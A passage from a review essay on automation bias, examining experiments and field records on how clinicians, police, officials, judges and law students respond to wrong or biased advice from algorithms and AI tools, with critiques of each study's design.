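Less experienced clinicians are usually easier to mislead. The inexperienced radiologists in the mammography experiment did much worse with wrong suggestions than the very experienced ones. In Goddard's experiment, GPs who had practised longer changed fewer answers (a correlation of −0.61). *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that non-specialists and junior trainees agree with wrong AI outputs more often. According to *Confidence in AI in general practice*, only 10% of GPs in research on skin cancer detection disagreed with an AI when it was wrong. Küper's dermatologists kept 86% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because some of the GPs would have been wrong without the AI.

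Experience could protect clinicians from wrong advice by lowering their trust or by giving them the knowledge to recognise an error. Küper and colleagues found support for the first explanation, as more experienced dermatologists trusted the AI less, and this partly explained why they relied on it less. They weren't significantly more accurate than their junior colleagues, so greater skill doesn't seem to explain their lower reliance.

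Choudhury and colleagues' results fit the second idea better. Participants with more than ten years' experience reported about as much trust overall as the others, but their trust fell further when a recommendation was wrong. They seem to have been better at spotting errors, not just more suspicious. The finding comes from an exploratory analysis of 68 people, so it needs confirming.

But skill doesn't always protect people. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations*, a review of AI in radiology, describes a re-analysis by Povyakalo and colleagues of data from 50 professionals who read 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts. The prompts raised the 44 less skilled readers' sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) by 1.6 percentage points for relatively easy cancers. However, the six most skilled readers' sensitivity for 15 difficult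 cancers fell by 14.5 percentage points when they used the prompts.

The best readers had the least to gain from the software, so it would be odd if they trusted it most. They may have taken the lack of a prompt as a reason to stop searching sooner. The estimated loss is very uncertain, though, because it comes from six readers and 15 cancers, and its 95% interval is 3 to 26 points.

### Before or after a first answer

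Clinicians in these experiments followed wrong advice at very different rates, probably in part because some had committed to an answer before they saw the advice.

| Experiment | When the advice appeared | Response to wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Küper and colleagues, dermatologists | After a first answer | Gave up 14% of right answers |
| Goddard, GPs | After a first answer | Gave up about 34% of right answers (estimate) |
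| Gaube and colleagues, radiologists | With the X-ray | About 50% of diagnoses wrong |
| Choudhury and colleagues, mostly nurses | With the case | Accepted 50% of recommendations |
| Lyell and colleagues, medical students | While prescribing | Obeyed 64% of false alarms |

The rows differ somewhat in what they measure, and also in their tasks and participants, so the table can't establish that the order matters. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* compares the two orders more directly, and reports that both physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own judgement.

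The overtrust explanation doesn't readily predict this. A system is no more reliable when its answer comes first, and physicians have no obvious reason to think it is. Gaube and colleagues suggest that early advice may anchor a physician to one diagnosis, so that she looks mainly for features that fit it. A radiologist who reads "pneumonia" before looking at the X-ray may find a shadow that seems to confirm it, regardless of how much she trusts the software.

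### Time pressure

The pathology experiment also tested the effect of time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had the experts assess 20 images alone and then, at least two weeks later, with the AI's estimates. They set a time limit for half of the images in each round.

The time limit moved the experts' final estimates further from the truth in negative consultations, but it did not make such consultations more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues also modelled each final estimate as a weighted average of the expert's first estimate and the AI's. The AI's estimate had nearly as much weight as the expert's own, and more when time was short.

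Greater trust is an unlikely explanation for the extra weight, as it is for Cao and colleagues' similar finding. Rosbach and colleagues think the experts used the AI to lighten their mental load. But a hurried expert also has good reason to rely less on her own estimate, because it is probably less accurate than usual. Even without a time limit, giving the AI almost as much weight as one's own estimate isn't obviously excessive. Rosbach and colleagues cite the view that moving halfway towards well-meant, independent advice is generally rational.

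Like the studies of negative consultations in Goddard's review, this experiment had no group that answered twice without help. Experts' estimates of tumour cells made two weeks apart will differ somewhat even without advice, so the 7% rate of negative consultations is best read as an upper limit on how often the AI's advice was responsible.

### Where readers looked

Most of this evidence concerns wrong advice, but clinicians can also be misled when a system gives no advice. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cancers less often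 and for less time.

The eye-movement recordings show that readers missed cancers at least partly because they searched less carefully. If they had examined the cancers as carefully as before and then deferred to the AI when it flagged nothing, their eye movements would have been normal. This finding fits well with the attention and shortcut explanations, and with the version of the overtrust explanation in which people who trust a system see less need to search.

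According to Sánchez, the AI affected the readers' gaze only when its prompts were wrong, which counts somewhat against that version. If trust had made them search less carefully in general, their gaze should also have changed when the AI was right. Prompts in the wrong places may instead have drawn their eyes away from the cancer. But ten readers are too few to rule out a small general effect, and the researchers had deliberately included unusually many AI errors.

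### Physicians and language models

A language model can give a wrong diagnosis with fluent reasons for it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. Half, chosen at random, received ChatGPT's unaltered recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The physicians could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician.

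Three physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each participant was in. The average score was 84.9% with the unaltered recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed ones, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so the adjusted loss on those cases was probably about 28 points on average, assuming the other three were unaffected.

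All of the physicians had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically, and they could use other diagnostic resources. They therefore probably knew that a language model could be wrong. But the published comparison doesn't show why they followed the wrong advice. A physician who has no diagnosis in mind may adopt a plausible one because it is better than nothing, which requires only modest trust. The trial also had no group without advice, so some of the 14-point difference between the groups given flawed and good advice may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than harm from the errors.

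Physicians can also make too little use of a language model. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Goh and colleagues suggest that some physicians may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but they didn't test this. Whatever the reason, the typical physician in this trial doesn't seem to have trusted the model too much.

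### Wrong advice at realistic rates

Researchers have to give participants a lot of wrong advice to study its effects. It made up 30% of the recommendations in Goddard's experiment, 30% of the suggestions after the opening cases in the mammography experiment, and just over half of the recommendations in Choudhury and colleagues' experiment. The participants also knew that no patient would be harmed. The error rates in these experiments therefore don't show how many patients would receive a wrong diagnosis in a hospital.

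The MASAI trial in Sweden, which Sánchez also reviews, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in actual breast screening to either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading. If the AI had caused many additional omission errors, more cancers should have been diagnosed between screening rounds. The AI group had slightly fewer, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference could be due to chance.

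This is reassuring about the overall effect of the AI, but it doesn't show that readers were free of automation bias, because a trial of this kind compares totals. If the software had led readers to miss 20 cancers they would have found alone, and helped them find 40 they would have missed, the totals would show only a gain of 20.

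## Experiments with officials, judges and lawyers

Most of the clinical experiments used questions with a right answer, so researchers could deliberately give wrong advice and count how many people followed it. Officials and judges often decide questions that have no right answer to check against, such as whether to keep a teacher on or how long a prison sentence should be. Researchers studying them have therefore tended to ask whether people follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert, or more readily when its advice matches what they already think.

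### Teachers' contracts

Later work on officials mostly starts from three experiments that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published in 2023. The first two asked members of the public to decide whether to renew teachers' contracts, and the third asked Dutch civil servants. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the teacher, and the researchers attributed the prediction to either an algorithm or a human expert. In the second and third experiments, they also varied the teachers' ethnic background by giving some of them Moroccan-sounding names.

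| Experiment | Participants | Did they follow the algorithm more than the expert? | Did they follow low scores more for minority teachers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 members of the public | No | Not tested |
| Second | 904 members of the public | No | Yes |
| Third | 1,345 civil servants | No, they followed it less | No |

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc concluded that there was no automation bias in any of the three experiments, meaning that participants were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. The comparison would have found no difference even if half of the participants had followed the prediction against the other evidence, regardless of its source. The results are therefore good evidence against the idea that people defer to a prediction because a computer made it. They do not show whether people trust predictions too much in general,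 and neither does the similar result for radiologists who received advice labelled as coming from an AI or a human.

Participants in the second experiment showed selective adherence, the tendency to follow automated advice mainly when it fits what one already believes. They were more likely to act on a low score if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This effect was about as strong with the expert's predictions as with the algorithm's, so it doesn't seem to depend on automation.

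The civil servants showed no such pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal over the Dutch tax authorities' algorithm had made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result, and the effect in the second experiment could also have been smaller than it looked. The same researchers thus found selective adherence in one experiment but not among the civil servants, who make such decisions in practice.

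### A different cause from overtrust

An official who overtrusts a system tends to follow it whatever it recommends, whereas one who adheres selectively accepts its output when it supports her view of the person she is judging and finds reasons to reject it when it doesn't. She can do this without trusting the system much. Telling her the system's true error rate would do little good, because her mistake starts with her view of the person.

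Imagine an experiment in which officials decide whether to investigate benefit claims for fraud. Every claim is sound, and the file shows it. A program wrongly flags half of the claims at random. Some claimants belong to a group that many of the officials associate with fraud. The percentages of claims that officials investigate might look like this:

| Cause of the errors | Other claimants, no flag | Other claimants, flag | Stereotyped group, no flag | Stereotyped group, flag |
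|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrust | 10% | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| Selective adherence | 10% | 15% | 10% | 50% |
| Prejudice alone | 10% | 10% | 50% | 50% |

A researcher who looked only at flagged claims could easily identify overtrust, but would struggle to tell selective adherence from prejudice alone. In both of those cases, officials investigate about half of the flagged claims from the stereotyped group and few flagged claims from other people. The researcher could tell them apart by comparing flagged with unflagged claims, because the flag affects officials' decisions under selective adherence but not under prejudice alone.

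The experimenter should also vary what officials are told about the program's accuracy. If overtrust is the cause, exaggerating the accuracy should lead officials to investigate more flagged claimants from both groups. If selective adherence is the cause, the exaggeration should matter much less than which group the claimant belongs to. Officials should state their beliefs about each group before they see any flags, because otherwise the experimenter has to assume that they share the stereotype.

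### Police officers and escape routes

In *'Just like I thought'*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested professional beliefs instead of ethnic stereotypes. They asked 124 Dutch police officers to help close off the area around a burglary, a cash-machine robbery and a stabbing. In each case a mock AI system recommended one of two locations. Interviews with officers had established which location fitted their professional judgement. For example, cash-machine robbers usually escape in fast cars by motorway, so the location near the motorway fitted.

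Officers rated their trust in each recommendation on a seven-point scale. The average was about 5.3 for recommendations that fitted their judgement and 4.9 for those that clashed with it. Explaining the recommendation made no significant difference. Both averages are well above the middle of the scale, so officers trusted both kinds of recommendation, which contradicts Selten and colleagues' statement that officers "only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought".

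Officers who trusted a recommendation more were also more likely to follow it, though the link was weak. Each extra point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the recommendation. For an officer otherwise equally likely to choose either location, that raises the chance of following the AI from 50% to 56%. Trust in the two kinds of recommendation differed by only 0.4 points, which would raise the chance from 50% to about 52%.

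Even this link may be only weak evidence about trust in the system, because one of the questions was whether the AI had given a correct recommendation. An officer who already believes that the robbers took the motorway will answer yes when the AI recommends going there, whatever she thinks of AI.

Selten and colleagues interpret the results as confirmation bias, but a well-calibrated officer would show the same pattern. Suppose she has good reason to be 80% sure that the robbers took the motorway, and knows that the system picks the right one of two routes 75% of the time. The system then has a 92% chance of being right if it names the motorway and a 43% chance if it names the other route, so she should trust the first recommendation more. To call this a bias, one would have to show that her belief about robbers was wrong or that she gave it too much weight, and the experiment had no true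 escape routes to compare her belief with.

The researchers had also included a group of officers who received no recommendation, but left it out of the analysis because it didn't bear on their hypotheses. That group would have helped measure automation bias by showing how often officers choose the less obvious location on their own, and so how many chose it because the AI recommended it.

### Biased scores for job applicants

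Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, looked for selective adherence in hiring. Their 260 participants were German speakers, and nearly four in five had no experience of human resources. Each reviewed eight male applicants for a management job and eight for a software job. A simulated algorithm had given every applicant a score out of 100, which participants could change. Half saw fair scores, and the other half saw scores that put Turkish applicants about ten points below equally qualified Germans.

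Matching the applicants is a clever solution to the lack of a right answer. Nobody can say whether an applicant deserves 78 or 84, but two people with the same qualifications should get roughly the same score.

Participants who saw biased scores changed them by an average of 11.8 points, but those who saw fair scores changed theirs by 9.5, so much of the editing had nothing to do with the bias. Compared with the fair-score group, participants who saw biased scores raised the Turkish applicants by about two points and lowered the matching Germans by about two. This closed around four points of a ten-point gap, mostly without participants identifying the problem. When asked, 54 of the 130 who had seen biased scores said that the algorithm favoured Germans, but so did 15 of the 130 who had seen fair scores, so the share who really detected the bias may be closer to a third.

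The evidence for selective adherence is thin. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach compared three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people with the size of the changes in each of the two jobs. One of the six correlations was significant, at −0.156, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. If attitudes had no effect and the six tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result would still be about one in four. The correlations also seem to include the participants who saw fair scores, and they do not account for the direction of the changes, so someone who marked down every Turkish applicant would have counted as relying less on the biased algorithm.

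A second result fits selective adherence a little better. People with more negative feelings towards Turks were less likely to report a bias in favour of Germans, although this too explained only about 5% of the variation. They may not have noticed the bias, or may have noticed it but not considered it unfair.

As in Skitka's and Goddard's experiments, participants gave their opinion of the system only afterwards. Among those who saw biased scores, people who noticed the bias rated the algorithm's fairness at 2.4 out of 5, and the others rated it at 3.8. Noticing the bias may have lowered their opinion of the algorithm, or they may have looked for bias because their opinion was already low.

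### Judges and law students with AI tools

The largest experiment with judges was about productivity. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. The first group received JudgeGPT and training in how to use it. JudgeGPT is an assistant that combines a language model with Pakistani statutes and case law. The second group received JudgeGPT and a general course on technology and law, and the third received only the general course. Districts with more judges from the first group resolved more cases. At the median level of exposure, the increase was 6.3%, and appeals fell slightly.

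Mehmood and colleagues asked judges about their attitudes to AI and whether they expected it to make them more productive. A judge can expect a tool to save her time without thinking that it is always right, so these answers do not measure overtrust. The researchers also did not plant wrong advice, which would hardly be acceptable in real cases. Appeals are a rather coarse check on errors. If JudgeGPT misstated a rule, the judge adopted it and neither side's lawyer noticed, nobody would appeal on that ground.

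Law students are easier to recruit than officials, judges or lawyers. In *AI-Powered Lawyering*, Schwarcz and colleagues randomly assigned upper-level law students to do six legal tasks with Vincent AI (a tool that bases its answers on retrieved legal sources), with OpenAI's o1-preview, or without AI. They report that both tools significantly improved the quality of the work. According to AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026), students using Vincent AI handed in about as many hallucinations, such as invented cases, as students without AI, while o1-preview introduced new ones.

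The wrong advice here came from the tools' own mistakes. A student who hands in a case the tool invented has made a commission error if she could have checked whether the case existed. But the reported results cover quality, speed and errors, not trust, so we don't know whether such a student believed the tool or was just in a hurry.

Schwarcz also worked on *Artificial Intelligence and Human Legal Reasoning*, a 2026 experiment at the University of Minnesota with about 100 law students. According to Midwest Frontier AI, one group used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from the outset and the other used it only to edit its final draft. The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the first group did better on later work even without the AI, and also mentions risks in using AI for revision. This finding about learning eases the fear that early help stops students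 from thinking, but it doesn't show how they would have treated a legal analysis that they had reason to think was wrong.

A survey comes closer to the question of trust, though it is not an experiment. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked 380 Indian law students how carefully they checked AI output. Those who had come across fabricated citations several times scored 4.2 out of 5 for checking, compared with 2.8 for those who never had. Coming across fabrications may have reduced students' trust and made them more careful, but students who check more will also find more fabrications.

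### Risk scores and anchors

Risk scores estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on how people use them. In a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, participants changed their prediction in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's. In another by Green and Chen, participants who saw the algorithm's advice predicted better than those who didn't, but worse than the algorithm alone. Algorithms of this kind make many mistakes, so some of the advice was bound to be wrong, but the typical participant still seems to have used it too little, like the dermatologists who kept most of their wrong answers.

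These studies report changes in predictions and accuracy, which can't show how much of the change was due to trust. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from the wider evidence, including records from real courts, that judges show little sign of over-relying on risk scores.

When a risk score does sway a judge, overtrust may not be the reason. Englich's *Blind or Biased?* reviews experiments on anchoring in sentencing. Even defence lawyers recommended longer sentences when the prosecutor demanded longer ones. A defence lawyer has no reason to regard the prosecutor as an impartial authority on the right sentence, so misplaced trust is an unlikely explanation. A risk score of 8 out of 10 might affect a judge in the same way. To test this, an experimenter could give some judges the same number from a source they have no reason to believe, and see how much of the effect remains.

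### Who takes part

Few of these studies test practising judges or lawyers. The hiring study used mostly students and employees from other fields, and the trials of legal AI tools used law students. Many other experiments on AI in court measure public opinion. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) had 7,651 participants rate the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants rated algorithms' decisions as less fair than humans' decisions, but the difference disappeared overall when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the review was minimal. This result is slightly worrying, but the study did not test how well judges review such recommendations.

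Members of the public may not represent professionals well. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public and found the academy sample less prone to automation bias and better calibrated in its views of AI. If the same is true of judges, experiments with the public will overstate judges' automation bias. The comparison doesn't show why the groups differed, since they probably differ in age and education as well as training.

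Law students know more law than the public, but they don't necessarily decide like judges. In experiments by Spamann and Klöhn, judges were more likely than students to rule for a sympathetic defendant and less influenced by precedent. *Judge AI* (2026) repeated these experiments with a language model in the judge's place, and the model followed the law much as the students had. A student who receives such a model's analysis may therefore have little reason to disagree with it. A judge would probably disagree more often, and researchers can find out whether people defer to a system only when those people disagree with it.

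### No agreed right answer

A harder problem in these experiments is deciding which rulings are correct. Suppose a judge intends to rule for a sympathetic defendant, reads an AI analysis that applies the precedent strictly, and changes her mind. If a correct decision is one that follows precedent, the AI's analysis led her to correct a mistake, but if judges should sometimes soften the law to reach a fair result, she has made a negative consultation. Researchers can't score her decision without taking a side in a long-standing debate about the role of judges. *Judge AI* similarly argues that whether AI could replace judges may depend less on progress in AI than on such questions.

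*Silicon Formalism* (2026) tested a language model in another experiment first run on judges. It notes that those judges paid little attention to the law, although this time sympathy didn't sway them either. Using their rulings to settle which answers are correct would therefore penalise anyone who followed an accurate statement of the law.

Risk scores can be checked against what released defendants do, because each one either commits another offence or doesn't. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi chose to review risk scores partly for this reason, and contrast them with questions such as the legal correctness of an opinion, which is "intrinsically difficult to measure". But nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. And if judges jail people for reasons that aren't in the data, such as a threat made in court, one can't assume that those people would have behaved like released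 defendants with the same score.

Judges also have aims other than predicting crime. A judge who jails a defendant scored as low-risk because the offence was serious may fully agree with the score. Counting that decision as a rejection of the algorithm would mistake a judgement about punishment for distrust.

Some legal questions do have clear answers. A cited case either exists or it doesn't, which is why courts have been able to identify so many AI errors in filings. It is usually also clear whether a deadline has passed. Researchers could plant such mistakes in an AI's analysis, ask judges beforehand how accurate they expect the analysis to be, and record whether the judges check it. This would test overtrust fairly well, but only on the parts of legal work that are easiest to check.

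For open questions, researchers could give two groups of judges the same case and opposite advice. Suppose 70% rule for the claimant when the AI recommends it, and 40% do so when the AI recommends the opposite. Then the rulings of at least 30 in every 100 judges depend on the advice. If the case has one right answer, one group received wrong advice, and researchers can detect the harm without knowing which group it was. But if good lawyers could defend either ruling, the judges may have done nothing worse than let the AI's advice settle a close case.

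## Hospitals, courts and agencies: records of systems in use

In nearly all of these experiments, the participants knew that no real defendant or patient depended on their answer. Hospitals, courts and child-protection agencies keep records of decisions that affected real people. Researchers can use these records to learn how often a system goes wrong in ordinary use, how often people catch its errors, and what happens to the patient or the family when they don't. They can also study pressures that are hard to recreate in a laboratory, such as a judge's worry about the next election.

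Researchers can seldom learn from these records why somebody followed the system. A doctor doesn't write in a patient's notes how reliable she thinks the software is, and usually nobody knows what she would have decided without it.

### Wrong readings of the heart

Most modern electrocardiogram (ECG) machines suggest a diagnosis, which a doctor is supposed to check. One common suggestion is atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that raises the risk of stroke. Doctors often treat it with anticoagulants, which reduce clotting but can cause serious bleeding, so a false diagnosis can do harm.

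*Black Box Warning* (Schwartz, Link and colleagues, 2023), a paper on language models in medicine, cites a study of computer-read ECGs as evidence of automation bias. It states that clinicians accepted wrong computer readings of atrial fibrillation in a quarter of cases. For the original study, *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (2004), Bogun, Anh and colleagues reread 2,298 ECGs, from 1,085 patients, that a computer had read as atrial fibrillation. The computer had been wrong about 382 of the patients, and for 92 of these (24%), the physician who ordered the ECG had not corrected the error.

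Thirty-nine patients then received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control heart rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. The 39 were 10% of all patients with a wrong reading, but 42% of those whose physician did not correct it. In 43 patients, the wrong reading became the final diagnosis.

Bogun and colleagues recommended teaching physicians to recognise these rhythms and misleading interference on an ECG. That would help physicians who can't tell that the computer is wrong more than those who can tell but defer to it anyway.

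A later study makes lack of skill look like the better explanation, at least outside hospitals. Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019), in *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, examined six months of ECGs from all 31 primary health care centres in one Swedish region. The computer had diagnosed atrial fibrillation or flutter (a related rhythm) in 988 patients and was wrong about 89. In 77 of the 89 cases, the records included the physician's own interpretation, and in 36 of those the physician had accepted the error. Twelve patients started anticoagulants they didn't need, though none had a major bleed. Lindow and colleagues also cite a hospital study by Hwan Bae and colleagues, which allows a useful comparison:

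| Study | Setting | Computer readings that were wrong | Errors that physicians left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bogun and colleagues | Hospital | 19% | 24% |
| Hwan Bae and colleagues | Hospital | 9% | 15% |
| Lindow and colleagues | Primary care | 9% | 47% |

The computers in the last two studies were wrong equally often, but physicians in primary care let errors stand about three times as often as those in the other study. If physicians leave errors alone because experience has taught them that the computer is nearly always right, the two groups should have behaved alike. The comparison is rough, because the studies used different software and some errors are harder to see than others. But Lindow and colleagues point out that primary care physicians need very broad knowledge and can't be expected to be experts in ECGs. In nine cases the physician asked a cardiologist, who corrected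 the diagnosis every time.

Some of the 36 uncorrected errors may not be automation bias, since the physicians may have had no contrary evidence that they could recognise. Lindow and colleagues relied on readers with more than ten, 20 and 30 years of experience to establish the right diagnoses, and they describe several of the computer's errors as not easy to detect. A family doctor who can't see the faint waves that rule out atrial fibrillation has little reason to doubt a computer that is right 91% of the time, so accepting its reading is sensible unless she can ask a cardiologist.

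Both studies included only patients whom the computer had diagnosed with atrial fibrillation or flutter, so they couldn't find omission errors. They also had no comparison group of physicians reading the same ECGs without a computer.

### Counting the benefits as well

A study that starts from a computer's errors can only find harm. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast screening started from all the women who came, so it also counted the cancers that radiologists found with the AI's help. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report that radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for standard reading by two radiologists. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* gives the counts behind these percentages:

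| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers diagnosed later, before the next screening | 82 | 93 |
| Total | 420 | 355 |
| Share found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer diagnosed later. The groups were almost the same size, so their total numbers of cancers should have been similar. Some of the extra cancers may be slow-growing tumours that would otherwise have been diagnosed years later or never. If the AI group had had 355 cancers in total, as the other group did, and still 82 diagnosed later, screening would have found 77% of its cancers. More than half of the improvement in that percentage therefore comes from the larger total. Sánchez notes that the trial was not designed to measure overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

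Omission errors caused by the AI would mostly appear among the cancers diagnosed later. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in the number of these cancers runs from 35% fewer with AI to 18% more. Radiologists in the trial showed no sign of accepting false marks, correctly clearing 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

Even so, the comparison doesn't isolate how radiologists respond to AI. The software also decided whether each mammogram needed one reader or two, so the trial compares two ways of organising a screening programme. Its results would look the same whether radiologists trusted the AI the right amount, or trusted it too much and the second reader caught some of the resulting errors.

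Long use of AI might also erode doctors' skills. Sánchez describes a study of colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel, that compared examinations done without AI before and after doctors began using it routinely. The share in which they found an adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, though other changes over the same period could explain the fall. If AI use did cause the fall, these doctors had lost some of their skill and would miss more of what the AI misses, even if they trusted it very little.

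### Bail judges who override

In many American courts, judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a computed risk score and a recommendation. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges in one city who were free to override both. NBER's summary of the findings, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024), reports that the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54% of recommendations to detain high-risk ones.

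Judges who override more than half of one kind of recommendation are not consistently deferring to the system. The low override rate for release recommendations isn't strong evidence of deference either, because judges would have released many of the low-risk defendants anyway.

The researchers also estimated how well the algorithm would have done if it had released the same number of people as each judge. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, pretrial misconduct was 2.4 percentage points more common among the defendants they released, and most of the judges chose their overrides no better than at random. The typical judge in this city would therefore have made better decisions by deferring to the algorithm more often.

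The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, apparently by using information it didn't have, such as whether a defendant had a drug problem. So the case files contained evidence against some of the recommendations. A judge who missed that evidence and followed such a recommendation made a commission error, even if she overrode the algorithm too often in general. Override rates don't show how often this happened.

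The first randomised trial in a working court has a similar limitation. It tested the Public Safety Assessment, a score based on nine facts about a defendant. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the score followed its recommendations 70% of the time, and that their decisions were as accurate as those made without it. Grimon and Mills (2025) point out in *Better Together?* that the trial evaluated only one judge, although Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write of "judges".

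A judge can also agree with a recommendation without relying on it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024), an analysis of the same trial, compares the recommendations with the decisions the judge made with and without seeing them. In both conditions, the recommendations sometimes differed from the judge's decisions, and tended to be harsher when they did. Suppose the judge would have made the recommended decision in 65 of every 100 cases without seeing the recommendation. An agreement rate of 70% with the recommendation would then mean that seeing it changed a net total of about five decisions.

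Stevenson and Doleac, cited by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, studied a sentencing tool in Virginia and found that its recommendations lost influence over the years. If experience with a tool tended to build excessive trust, the tool's influence should have grown.

Judges seem to follow some recommendations more readily than others. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) describes research on bail in Kentucky, where judges ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. In Virginia, judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than other people with the same score. This looks like selective adherence, which the experiments with Dutch civil servants did not find. The judges may have known things about these defendants that the researchers couldn't see, but that is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

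### Blame, elections and official advice

Kentucky also provides some of the best evidence that people follow a system for reasons other than trust in its accuracy. Judges there already received a computed risk level for each defendant. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to demand money bail from defendants with low or moderate risk. The risk calculation stayed the same, which allowed Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, to separate the effect of the recommendation from the effect of the prediction.

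Lenient decisions for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by 50%. Part of this rise might have come from judges who had never looked at the risk levels until the policy required it. Albright estimates that judges had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, she attributes an increase of 30% to 40% to the recommendation alone, in cases close to the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions also rose by about 15 percentage points for defendants who faced minor charges and had no risk factors, even though a risk level could give judges almost no new information about them.

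If judges had followed the system only because they believed its predictions, adding a recommendation should have made no difference. Albright suggests that it mattered because, when a released defendant commits a crime, a judge who followed the official advice can share the blame with whoever designed it.

That is plausible, but her results also fit other explanations. Judges may have used the recommendation as a mental shortcut, to avoid working out what to do about a "moderate" risk. It may also have persuaded some judges that leniency was the right policy. None of these explanations requires a judge to overestimate how well the algorithm predicts crime. The study is evidence about why people rely on a system, but it doesn't show that the additional lenient decisions were mistakes.

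This explanation fits the Canadian survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, in which judges and lawyers preferred risk tools for their own protection. The survey didn't observe decisions, but it recorded people's views, which are missing from the Kentucky records of court decisions.

Elections can have a similar effect. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, studied bail judges who had to win competitive elections to keep their jobs. These judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before an election, but returned to normal soon afterwards. They probably feared that a defendant they had released against advice would commit a crime during the campaign. It is hard to believe that their trust in the algorithm rose before polling day and fell again the following month.

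Judges also follow wrong advice that didn't come from a computer. Albright describes a study by Bushway, Owens and Piehl of sentencing guidelines, which recommend a sentence for each offender. Court staff in Maryland sometimes worked out the recommendation incorrectly, and their mistakes affected the sentences that judges imposed. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) report in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* that judges more readily followed mistakes that were too lenient towards violent offenders than mistakes that were too harsh. These judges may have trusted the guidelines too much, but they weren't trusting a machine, so some of what looks like automation bias in courts may be a tendency to follow any official recommendation.

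People may also ignore a system without distrusting it. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and state sentencing commission staff, about a risk assessment tool the state introduced in 2020. The judges overwhelmingly ignored it and called it "useless" and "a non-thing". Even firm supporters of risk assessment criticized this tool.

Pruss attributes this mainly to how the courts worked. After years of public criticism, the commission had removed so much from the tool that it showed judges only "Additional Information" or "NA". "Additional Information" was a suggestion to order a report on the defendant, but each county already had its own customs about when to order one. Judges were also poorly informed about the tool. Only 17% of the judges whom Pruss approached agreed to talk, and they were probably more familiar with such tools than most.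 Because the judges never saw the score, their behaviour does not show how reliable they thought it was.

### Child-protection screeners and wrong scores

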